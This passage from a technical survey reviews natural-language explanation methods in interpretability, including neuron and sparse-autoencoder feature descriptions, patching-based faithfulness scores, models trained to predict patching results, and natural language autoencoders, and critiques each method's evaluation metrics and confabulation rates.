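To test the rankings, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-ranked parts of the input, up to a fifth of its tokens, and measured how much the output changed. The parts MExGen ranked highest were more influential than those an existing method chose on seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. MExGen also did at least as well as asking a model to rank the parts itself. With a small model, MExGen scored 18.9 on one dataset, while the model's own ranking scored 9.5. With DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, the gap was smaller, at 12.7 to 10.5 on the same dataset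 and 14.1 to 13.5 on another.

In the automated tests, the probability score gave the most consistent results, whichever measure the researchers used to evaluate it. But when 88 machine-learning practitioners compared it with one of the similarity scores, 57% thought the similarity score explained the summary better and 35% preferred the probability score. The practitioners may simply have cared more about the meaning of the summary than its exact words.

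MExGen shows which parts of the input mattered but does not give an alternative reply. *CELL your Model* (2024) looks for one by making small changes to the prompt until the new reply contradicts the original or is less preferable. The explanation consists of both prompts and their replies. The method needs a measure of distance between texts that is meaningful to the user, but it does not need a list of possible outputs.

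### Vocabulary size and likely alternatives

None of these studies varied vocabulary size directly, so they can't show how much it matters by itself. But we can work out part of the answer. If we deleted 40,000 unlikely tokens from GPT-2 Small's output without retraining it, the remaining logits would stay the same, and so would every head's effect on the difference between the "Mary" and "John" logits. An explanation of that difference would therefore be just as short and just as accurate as before.

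The probability of "Mary" would change, but only slightly. The probability of a target t depends on its lead over each foil f:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + sum over all foils of e^−(logit of t − logit of f))

A single foil whose logit is 1 below the target's adds 0.37 to the sum. 50,000 foils that are all 15 below it add only about 0.015 altogether, so if they were the only foils, the target would have a probability of 98.5%. The target's probability therefore depends mostly on how many foils have logits close to its own, and in many contexts only a few do.

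How much there is to explain may depend more on the number of distinctions among the likely alternatives than on the number of alternatives. If a model's likely next words are ten sports, one explanation of why it will name a sport covers all ten. If they are "Mary", "John" and "the", there are fewer alternatives but two distinctions to explain. Yin and Neubig's groups of foils suggest that there are often far fewer distinctions than foils, though they did not measure how the number of distinctions grows.

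Training a model with a larger vocabulary differs from deleting tokens after training, because the network might learn to compute its answers differently. A larger vocabulary could make explanations worse by filling a lens's list with near-duplicates such as "black", "Black" and "BLACK". It could also make them better, because an ordinary lens could display the whole concept "black hole" if it were a single token. Researchers could test this by training models that differ only in vocabulary size and comparing how long their explanations have to be at the same accuracy.

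Counting only the likely alternatives can leave out rare outputs that matter. Someone checking whether a model might recommend a dangerous drug cares about that drug's name even if its probability is one in 10,000. Explaining why the model ranked a safe drug above the dangerous one takes at most 144 head effects in GPT-2 Small, the same as for any other pair of tokens. But it is hard to know in advance which of the 50,256 foils to ask about.

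## Sentences written about neurons and circuits

Lists of tokens and tables of effects take effort to read, so researchers have tried using language models to turn them into sentences. These methods start with a component of the network or a measurement of what that component does. But a sentence based on a sound measurement can still be misleading, so researchers need to test the sentence separately.

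### Describing and scoring neurons

In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description, such as "days of the week".
2. GPT-4 then reads only the description and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
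3. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

This is a simulatability test with GPT-4 as the reader. A correlation of 1 means that the predicted and actual activations rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. In an invented example, a neuron described as "cities" has activations of 0, 0, 8, 0 and 4 on five tokens. Only the third token is a city, so GPT-4 predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.875, although the description misses one of the two tokens that activate the neuron.

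Only about 1,700 of the descriptions scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the work that the vast majority scored poorly and that humans wrote better ones. It also points out that the descriptions cover only what activates a neuron, not the effect the neuron then has. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences.

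### Tests on new inputs and under intervention

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They treated each one as a claim that the neuron is active on everything that fits the description and nothing else. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large body of text for anything else that activated the neuron.

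On average, a neuron was active on only 64% of the examples that fit its description, and only 50% of the examples that activated it fit the description. For instance, the "days of the week" neuron was active in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday.

A description with such errors can still score high because GPT-4's score came from ten passages, five that activated the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but this affects the score only if a random passage contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains it, the chance that at least one of the five does is about 0.5%.

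They also tested whether the model uses these neurons as the descriptions suggest. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If some neurons carry the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers ran tests like this on numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, choosing which neurons to patch based on their GPT-4 scores for the concept. Except on numbers, this worked about as well as choosing neurons at random.

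Choosing neurons whose activations best tracked the relevant tokens worked much better than choosing them by their descriptions. In the first layer, the top 20% by that measure produced 80% of the effect. So some neurons did have enough influence, but the descriptions were a poor guide to them. Huang and colleagues still found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour, so even a perfect description of one neuron would probably not explain an output.

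Some descriptions are also worded too vaguely. "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether a question mark counts, and more than 30% of the descriptions contained the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest using a formal language, such as a programming language, instead. That would remove the ambiguity, but it would also lose much of the benefit of using ordinary sentences.

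### Feature descriptions today

Researchers now usually describe the features of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons, but the procedure has changed little. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a Gemini model writes a description of at most 20 words for each feature, then uses it to predict how strongly each of 50 documents activates the feature. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

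The main improvement is that some descriptions now cover a feature's effects. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active mostly in sentences about business and competition. Amplifying it makes the model write about war. The two facts suggest that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither fact would suggest alone.

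They compared the usual method of describing a feature, which uses the texts that activate it most, with two methods that use its effects on the model's output. One multiplies the feature's direction by the unembedding matrix, as the logit lens does with an activation, and lists the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses most. The other amplifies the feature while the model processes random text, and lists the tokens whose logits change most. In each case, GPT-4o mini turned the evidence into a description.

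The researchers then tested each description in two ways. In the input test, another model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first group activated it more on average. In the output test, a judge read three sets of text, each written while the researchers amplified a different feature, and had to pick the set that matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

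The usual method did better on the input test and the effect-based methods did better on the output test, often by 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three kinds of evidence generally worked better on both tests than using any one alone. In a sample of 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests, the input and output descriptions were similar for only 41% and had no clear relation for 13%.

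A description of outputs may also hold only in some contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites evidence that the effect of steering a model can vary between prompts and sometimes goes against the intended direction.

Short descriptions can also fail to distinguish one feature from another. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features that human experts had labelled. The labels averaged three words, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" alone covered 101 features in two models. Identifying one feature out of 722 takes about 9.5 bits, but the labels provide 6.65 bits on average, which leaves a reader with the equivalent of about seven candidates.

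McCann expects automated labeling to give different features the same label at least as often, but has not tested this. The sample may exaggerate the problem, since many of its features concern singular and plural words. A shared label can be accurate for every feature that has it, but it becomes a problem when someone wants to know which of the 101 features to change, or reads that a model "uses the plural nouns feature" and assumes there is only one.

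The scores are hard to interpret. In a common test called fuzzing, a language model reads a description and a passage with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored results from Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features. Passages that did not activate the feature averaged 3.6 marks, compared with 1.9 for those that did. A rule that only counted marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, where guessing gives 0.5. The language models, which had read the descriptions, reached 0.838. This rule used advance information about how many marks the non-activating passages carried, but a version without it still scored higher than the language models on 500 new features, by 0.902 to 0.844.

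The language models do not seem to have used this shortcut, and Chen did not find that published rankings of features were wrong. The descriptions also appear to contain real information. On passages without these cues, one scoring model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it was given the right description, and 0.013 when it was given another feature's. But a score of 0.84 means little by itself if counting marks can produce a score of 0.97. McCann also cites research by Heap and colleagues in which features from networks with random weights scored about as well as features from trained ones. A feature can therefore be easy to describe without being part of anything the network has learned.

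A low score is also ambiguous, because the description may have missed a pattern or the feature may not have one. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to separate these cases by comparing descriptions from several language models on several scores, then asking a human researcher to judge selected features. They acknowledge that the language models may agree only because they share biases.

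Some published labels are wrong. Li and colleagues examined 100 cases in which a model they had trained to describe features disagreed completely with the label on Neuronpedia. They blamed the label in about 44 cases and their own model in 27. Most of the rest involved features that are almost never active. One feature was active on phrases such as "rather than", but its label referred to technical terms about computation.

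### Six attention heads in one sentence

Describing components one by one does not explain how they produce an output together. Mahale (2026), in *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, tries to do this for the Mary and John task. Mahale patched each of GPT-2 Small's heads on 50 prompts, using corrupted prompts with the names swapped, and kept the six heads with the highest average recovery:

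| Role | Heads and their recovery | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | L9H9 (17.4%) and L9H6 (6.3%) | 23.7% |
| S-inhibition heads | L8H10 (12.3%) and L7H3 (10.3%) | 22.6% |
| Backup name movers | L10H6 (8.9%) and L10H0 (6.2%) | 15.1% |
| All six heads | | 61.4% |

L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero. The roles come from the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. Mahale then produced an explanation for each prompt in two ways, by filling in a fixed template and by giving the data to a language model. For the original Mary and John prompt, they gave these reasons for the output "Mary":

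| Method | Reason |
|---|---|
| Template | "L9H9 and L9H6 attend to it with high attention, copying the indirect object" |
| Language model | "L9H9 attends to Mary with 66.5% attention while giving John only 7.0%", which identifies Mary as the recipient |

Both sentences omit most of the patching results. The language model's sentence mentions one head, which had a recovery of 17.4%, and the template's mentions two, which had a combined recovery of 23.7%. Neither mentions the S-inhibition heads, which turn attention away from John, so neither explains why L9H9 attends to Mary. The only numbers in the sentences are attention weights, which did not come from patching and do not show that a head affected the output.

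Mahale evaluated the set of six heads rather than the heads that each sentence mentions. The two measures are

sufficiency = sum of the heads' contributions / clean logit difference

comprehensiveness = 1 − (logit difference without the heads / clean logit difference)

The reported sufficiency is 100% on every prompt, with a standard deviation of zero, which is hard to reconcile with the 61.4% total. If a head's contribution is its share of the logit difference, as the paper's wording suggests, the sufficiency should be 61.4%. If the contributions are raw changes in the logit difference, it should be about 126%, because the clean and corrupted averages were 3.36 and −3.53, a gap of 6.89, and 61.4% of that gap is 4.23, which is 126% of 3.36. Perhaps the code capped values at 100%, which would explain the lack of variation, but the paper does not mention a cap.

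The effects of single heads can't simply be added up. To show that the six heads are sufficient together, Mahale would have had to remove the other heads, as Wang and colleagues did when they tested their circuit.

The comprehensiveness of 22% is easier to believe. It means that removing all six heads lowers the logit difference only from 3.36 to about 2.6, so the model still clearly favours "Mary", presumably because of other backup heads. Comprehensiveness varied widely between prompts and was below 15% for about a third of them. It had almost no correlation with the model's confidence (0.009), so a confident answer did not indicate a more complete explanation.

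Mahale combines the two measures into an F1 score, their harmonic mean. The six heads scored 36.0%, well above the 20.6% for heads chosen by their attention patterns. But six random heads scored 35.6%, and removing them did slightly more damage than removing the original six. The random heads also had a sufficiency of 46.7%, although six heads out of 144 should account for only about 4% of the total effect on average. These results give little reason to think the F1 score can distinguish a good explanation from a bad one.

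Mahale reports that the language model's explanations were 66% better in quality than the template's, with scores of 99% and 60%. According to the paper's appendix, an explanation earns one point each for mentioning:

- specific heads
- actual attention percentages
- the predicted name
- the indirect object's name
- the subject's name

In this task, the predicted name is also the indirect object's name, so writing "Mary" earns two points. The template lost points only because it left out the percentages and "John". Adding them would raise its score to 100% without making it more informative about the mechanism.

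The score also depends little on whether a reader could use the explanation. "The model picks the name that has appeared only once" would score zero, although it lets a reader predict the output on nearly every ordinary prompt. A sentence that gave the right heads and percentages could score 100% even if it got the heads' roles backwards. The paper's main text lists somewhat different criteria, including a limit of 50 words, but those do not measure understanding either. Mahale acknowledges that the study had no human evaluation.

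### Comparing the causes of an answer and its explanation

Patching can also test a model's explanation of its own answer. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria use patching to measure whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same parts of the network. They accept that the patching results would themselves be an explanation, but consider them less intuitive than sentences.

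The model answers a question and then explains its answer. The researchers prepare a second version of the question that differs in a few words and has a different answer. For example, the model might have to decide whether a room with blue curtains could be a room with red curtains, and the altered version changes "blue" to "red". The researchers then patch activations from the original question into the altered one, one token and layer at a time, and record how much each patch raises the probability of the original answer. They arrange these effects in a grid with a row for every token and a column for every layer. They make a second grid for the explanation, averaging over the explanation's tokens.

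The score is the cosine similarity between the two grids, which compares their patterns but not their overall size. Suppose three patches have effects of 4, 1 and 0 on the answer. If their effects on the explanation are 2, 0.5 and 0, the score is 1, because the proportions are the same. If their effects on the explanation are 0, 1 and 4, the score is 0.06.

The study covered Google's Gemma-2 models in three sizes, each with and without instruction tuning (training to follow instructions), on 100 examples from each of three datasets. These are the average scores, multiplied by 100:

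| Task | 2B | 2B tuned | 9B | 9B tuned | 27B | 27B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 13 | 25 | 18 | 39 | 34 | 37 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 8 | 11 | 26 | 41 | 34 | 39 |
| Spotting illogical statements | −6 | 44 | 24 | 40 | 39 | 51 |

The tuned model scored higher in all nine comparisons, and larger models usually scored higher than smaller ones. However, the prompts for the untuned models included three worked examples, while those for the tuned models included none, which may account for some of the difference.

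Other measures of faithfulness can give quite different results. An earlier method also compares the causes of the answer with those of the explanation, but it looks only at input tokens and doesn't use patching. On the commonsense questions, the tuned 2B model scored 74 and the tuned 27B model scored 15 under the earlier method, compared with 25 and 37 under the patching method. Yeo and colleagues argue that the earlier method is unreliable because it tests the model on unnatural inputs with parts missing.

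More basically, the patching score does not depend directly on whether the explanation is true. For example, "the curtains are different colours" and "the curtains are the same colour" could both depend on the word "blue" in the same layers. Honest explanations may also score low, since writing a sentence could require different computations from choosing an answer.

One of the paper's example questions is what kind of parents make the happiest child. Both 27B models chose "loving couple". The tuned model's explanation, that such a couple provides a supportive and nurturing environment, scored 0.56. The untuned model's explanation was that birth, sex and adoption are related to parents but "loving couple" describes parents best. It scored 0.70, though it hardly explains the choice. A high score therefore does not show that an explanation's content is correct, although a low score is a reason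 to distrust the explanation.

The method also takes a lot of compute, because it needs a separate run for each combination of token and layer. A 50-token question in a 40-layer model would require 2,000 runs.

### Training models to predict patching results

Li and colleagues take a more direct approach by training a model to write the result of a patching experiment without running it. The researchers can run each experiment, so they know the correct sentence for every training example.

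The experiments use pairs of factual prompts, such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of", each followed by a list of possible answers. The researchers patch an activation from the Rome prompt into the Paris prompt, at one token and across a block of neighbouring layers, and record whether the most likely answer changes from France. The model being trained receives the Paris prompt, the location of the patch and the activation, which takes the place of a word in its input. It then writes either that the answer would stay the same or what it would change to. Because most patches don't change the answer, the researchers balance the data so that about half of the examples use a patch that does.

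They ran these experiments on Qwen3-8B and then trained two models to predict the results, one starting from Qwen3-8B itself and the other from Llama-3.1-8B:

| Model making the prediction | Whole sentence correct | Whether the answer changes (F1) | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 80.2% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained without the activation | 59.9% | 76.5% | 68.6% |
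| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 73.9% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 24.4% | 18.8% |

Qwen predicted its own results better than Llama did. This was not just because Qwen is a better predictor, since Llama also did better than Qwen when Llama was the model being patched, by 48.6% to 41.7%. Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own computations. (Strictly, the model being explained stays fixed, and a retrained copy of it makes the predictions.)

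This conclusion is less clear because Qwen got 59.9% of the sentences right even without access to the activation that the researchers patched in, which is more than Llama got right with it. Much of Qwen's advantage may therefore come from predicting how a model like itself tends to respond, rather than from reading its internal state. The location of a patch also helps predict its effect. In the test data for Llama, patching the subject's last token in the first eight layers changed the answer in 449 of 478 cases, so a predictor could do well there by always predicting a change.

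A correct prediction covers the effect of one intervention on one prompt. If the patch would change "France" to "Italy", the activation carries enough information about the country to change the answer. The reader still would not know how later layers use that information, or whether the same patch would work on another prompt. If the answer would stay the same, the patch might still greatly reduce its probability, or another part of the network might compensate for the change.

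The reader also can't tell which predictions are correct. Four blocks of layers and 14 tokens give 56 possible patches, so at 64% accuracy about 20 predictions would be wrong. The real number could be higher or lower, because the balanced test data contains a far larger share of patches that change the answer than a full set would.

Li and colleagues recommend checking such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. For a single patch, the check takes only a few runs of the model, so the prediction saves little computation. The prediction could be more useful for choosing which of thousands of possible patches to try first.

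## Sentences generated from activations

Li and colleagues could train a model to predict patching results because they could run every experiment to get the right answer. Nobody knows the right answer to the broader question of what an activation contains, so there are no correct descriptions to train on. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a natural language autoencoder (NLA) that can be trained without such descriptions. The NLA, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, is a pair of language models. The verbalizer describes an activation in English, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must carry a lot of information about the original.

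### Training the verbalizer and the reconstructor

Both models start as copies of the model whose activations they will explain. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the activation replacing one token. It then writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the passages, and a learned linear formula converts its own activation at the last token into a reconstruction of the original activation.

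Training minimises the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

loss = average of ‖h − r(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation, z is the description and r(z) is the reconstruction. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so only its direction counts. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

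A reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced the average activation, h̄, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For example, if always guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error were 0.15, the NLA would explain 70% of the variance.

A newly copied verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a later layer's activation in place of a word. Training therefore starts with text summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 is given texts cut off at random points and asked to list the features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. Claude isn't given the activations, so its summaries are guesses about what they contain. The verbalizer learns to write the summary when given the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation when given the summary. After this stage, the pair explains about 30–40% of the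 variance.

Reinforcement learning then improves the descriptions. In the NLAs for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with lower reconstruction errors more likely. The reconstructor also learns to make smaller errors on the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the way it wrote at the start. The variance explained rises to 60–80%, and each doubling of the number of training steps adds roughly the same amount.

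The loss doesn't require a description to be true, or even to be in English. Some early runs that skipped the summaries ended in garbled text even though the variance explained had gone up. A verbalizer's ordinary-looking sentences could also contain a hidden code. To check for one, the researchers reordered the passages, paraphrased them and translated them into French before reconstruction. The variance explained dropped only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the sentences' meaning.

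A feature that decides the next word may account for very little of the variance, so a description that scores 70% doesn't necessarily contain 70% of what matters. The descriptions are also long. Anthropic's NLAs produce about 500 tokens per activation, so describing a single layer at all 14 positions of the Mary and John prompt would take about 7,000 tokens.

### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The NLA's explanation of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit many times, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme. If so, changing the part of the activation that represents the rabbit should change the rhyme.

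The researchers edited the explanation, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

Δ = r(edited explanation) − r(original explanation)

They then added this difference to the model's real activation at the line break, with a chosen strength α:

new activation = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

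At strengths of 0.5 and above, where the added vector is at least half as long as the activation, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The experiment is good evidence that the direction the reconstructor associates with these words can affect the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the original activation contained a plan, because adding a large "mouse" vector might promote the word "mouse" whatever the model had planned. A stricter test would add the same vector at a token whose explanation doesn't mention a rabbit.

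The researchers also replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it reliably made the older Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse" when they used an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The plan in Opus 4.6 may be at another layer or spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction may lose it.

Another experiment makes it less likely that the edits work only by promoting words. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. At the token that closes the formula, the explanations mentioned the reward for even numbers. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five explanations, averaged the resulting differences and added the average at that token. This produced odd answers much more often than adding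 a random vector of the same kind, and every answer was still a number. The edit contained no numbers and didn't mention odd ones. However, the original behaviour was fragile, since it changed with the size of the reward in the formula and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

### True themes and false details

NLA explanations also contain mistakes. The explanations for the couplet quoted "Here is a verse that's short and sweet" as an earlier line, but the prompt doesn't contain it. To find out which claims are more reliable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Haiku 4.5 split explanations into claims and check each one against the source text.

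*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of its claims about details. The wrong details were usually related to the text. For example, one explanation for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentions.

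The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, and found that a claim in the final token's explanation was more likely to be true if the explanations for earlier tokens contained it too. This repetition is useful evidence but not independent confirmation, because neighbouring activations have much in common and could lead the verbalizer to produce the same false claim.

On average, deleting a true claim from an explanation raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text raised it more than deleting an unrelated false one. But these differences were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

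All three checks concern claims about the text. Claims about the model's thinking are harder to verify, and Anthropic's auditors treat them as hypotheses to test by other methods.

### Useful and unsupported at the same time

An explanation with many mistakes may still be informative. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, therefore measured usefulness and accuracy separately. They gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash three separate jobs, each with only the information it needed:

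- As the utility judge, it saw only the explanation and answered questions, such as what the text's topic was or which of ten passages came next.
- As the source-support judge, it saw the explanation and the text, and marked each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
- As the writing judge, it saw only the explanation and counted passages that were unclear, inconsistent or repetitive.

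These are the results for four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models:

| Model explained | Questions about the text answered correctly | Next passage identified | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

One example helps show how all these numbers can be high at once. Jonn Hart is a stage name, and the source text gives his real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The Qwen explanation gives the full name as Kristopher Ellis and then as Tracy Ellzell. Both are wrong, but a reader would still learn that the text was revealing somebody's real name, and could probably pick the right continuation from a list of ten.

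Lek and colleagues then trained new NLAs on three open models and tracked them during reinforcement learning. To test whether the explanations contained specific information, they used pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked the utility judge who lent the book. They compared the probability the judge assigned to the right answer when given the right explanation with the probability it assigned when given the explanation of the other text. At the start of reinforcement learning, the first probability was typically about two to three times the second. Within a few hundred updates, it was 3 to 11 times the second, depending on the model.

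Over the same training, the explanations also gained unsupported claims and writing defects. The correlation between the variance explained and an index combining both problems was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus, a Swiss open model. Any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated, so these correlations don't show that better reconstruction requires more confabulation. Lek and colleagues leave that question open.

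Results from other studies differ. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training in Anthropic's NLAs. Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B with a smaller dataset and found that the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6%. The studies used different models and judges, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but none found that normal training made an NLA's claims more accurate overall.

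A claim that the source text doesn't support may still be true of the model. The prompt for the couplet mentions a carrot but no rabbit, so a judge comparing the explanation with the prompt could mark "rabbit" as unsupported, even though it was probably the most informative part of the explanation. Activations may also contain plans, guesses about the user and mistaken beliefs that don't appear in the text. A verbalizer could make the opposite error by inferring a true fact about the text that the activation doesn't contain. Still, the model probably wasn't representing most of the invented names and quotations, so rates of 76–93% are a reason to distrust the details.

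### A reward for ruling things out

Lek and colleagues also identified a kind of information that the usual reward ignores. Suppose an activation can point in only four directions, right, left, up or down, and that all four are equally likely. An explanation that says "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities, so it is informative. But it doesn't help the reconstructor, which has to commit to a single direction:

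| Explanation | Squared error if the reconstructor guesses "right" | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 for right, 4 for left, 2 for up, 2 for down | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | 0 for right, 4 for left | 2 |

No other guess does better in either case. In general, the lowest possible average error is

2 − 2 × ‖average of the activations that fit the explanation‖

Right and left cancel out, so their average is zero, the same as the average of all four directions. An explanation gets a higher reward only if it changes this average.

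Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation:

noisy activation = a × h + b × noise, where a² + b² = 1

The reconstructor has to estimate the noise. Suppose the activation points right, and the noise has moved it halfway between right and up. Without an explanation, the best estimate lies between the two. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up, so the estimate moves to the right. The verbalizer's reward depends on the error in estimating the noise, summed over many noise levels. Here, "horizontal" raises the reward by about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the information gained by halving the number of possibilities.

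The middle noise levels are the most useful. With almost no noise, the reconstructor can recover the activation without the explanation, and with almost nothing but noise, it again predicts an average.

Flow-NLA's explanations were about as useful as those of ordinary NLAs and contained fewer unsupported claims:

| Model | Training | Questions answered correctly | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per explanation |
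|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Ordinary | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Results were mixed on one measure of usefulness, in which the utility judge had to predict whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Flow-NLA did better on Gemma (84.8 against 82.4) but worse on Apertus (69.6 against 73.6) and Qwen (72.9 against 74.9).

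It is also unclear why the new reward reduces confabulation. The four-direction example shows that ordinary training can fail to reward useful information, but doesn't explain why that training produces false names. Like ordinary training, Flow-NLA never compares an explanation with the source text, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may still reward unsupported wording. They add that differences in how they ran the models make it hard to attribute the improvement to the new reward alone. Even with Flow-NLA, most claims lacked support in the text.

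### Identifying an activation without describing it

*Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles* (Chalnev, March 2026) independently described a very similar method two months before Anthropic's paper. Chalnev generated a description for each of 1,000 activations from Qwen3-8B, turned each description back into an activation, and looked for the closest original. The closest was the correct one 95.7% of the time. But the descriptions were often wrong. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev concluded that the retrieval score "mostly confirms that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good".

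A description with the wrong name and the wrong objects can still pick out the right activation, because few of the other 999 come from a text in which a girl gives away countable objects. The descriptions also leave out information that is easy to find in the activation. On multiplication problems with two-digit answers, a linear probe (a simple classifier applied directly to the activation) identified the first digit of the answer every time, while only 52% of the descriptions contained that digit. Even a description with the right answer would not show that the activation contained the answer, because the verbalizer could have decoded the problem from the activation and computed the answer itself.

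Zhang and Turner tested how true an NLA's explanations need to be for it to reconstruct activations. They trained one NLA in the usual way and another on summaries in which Claude was told to make every statement false. After this first stage of training, the NLA trained on false summaries explained 33% of the variance and the normal one 61%. By the end of reinforcement learning, the figures were 68% and 70%, but only 0.7% of the claims made by the NLA trained on false summaries were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one.

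Training removes text that carries no information. When Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, the sentence disappeared from the NLA's explanations within 100 training steps. Training may not remove a false statement, because the statement can vary with the input and the reconstructor can learn what it indicates.

In the false summaries, however, Claude almost always quoted the text's last word correctly, and the passage about the last token seems to contain most of the information. An NLA whose summaries consisted only of that passage reached 67%. The reconstruction score may therefore depend largely on a few correct words.

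Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, turn this into a general argument. They imagine an explanation with two claims, that the activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Those two words may be all that the reconstructor needs to identify the activation. If so, deleting the second claim would not change the score, and neither would replacing it with a false purpose, such as estimating the reader's social class, provided that the new words didn't move the reconstruction. The score measures how close the reconstruction comes to the activation, so a description of what the activation does raises the score only if it moves the reconstruction closer, whether or not the description is true.

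In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' deletion test, true claims mattered more to reconstruction than false ones, which may seem to count against this. Šekrst and Geld reply that the test covered only claims about the text, and that false but related claims mattered more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score measured closeness rather than truth.

The editing experiments are a harder test of the argument. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" changed the reconstruction, which changed what the model wrote. Šekrst and Geld answer that the new word only led the reconstructor to a different region of activation space. The evidence for the claim about the rhyme was the effect on the model's output rather than the reconstruction score, because a misleading word that led to the same region would have had the same score.

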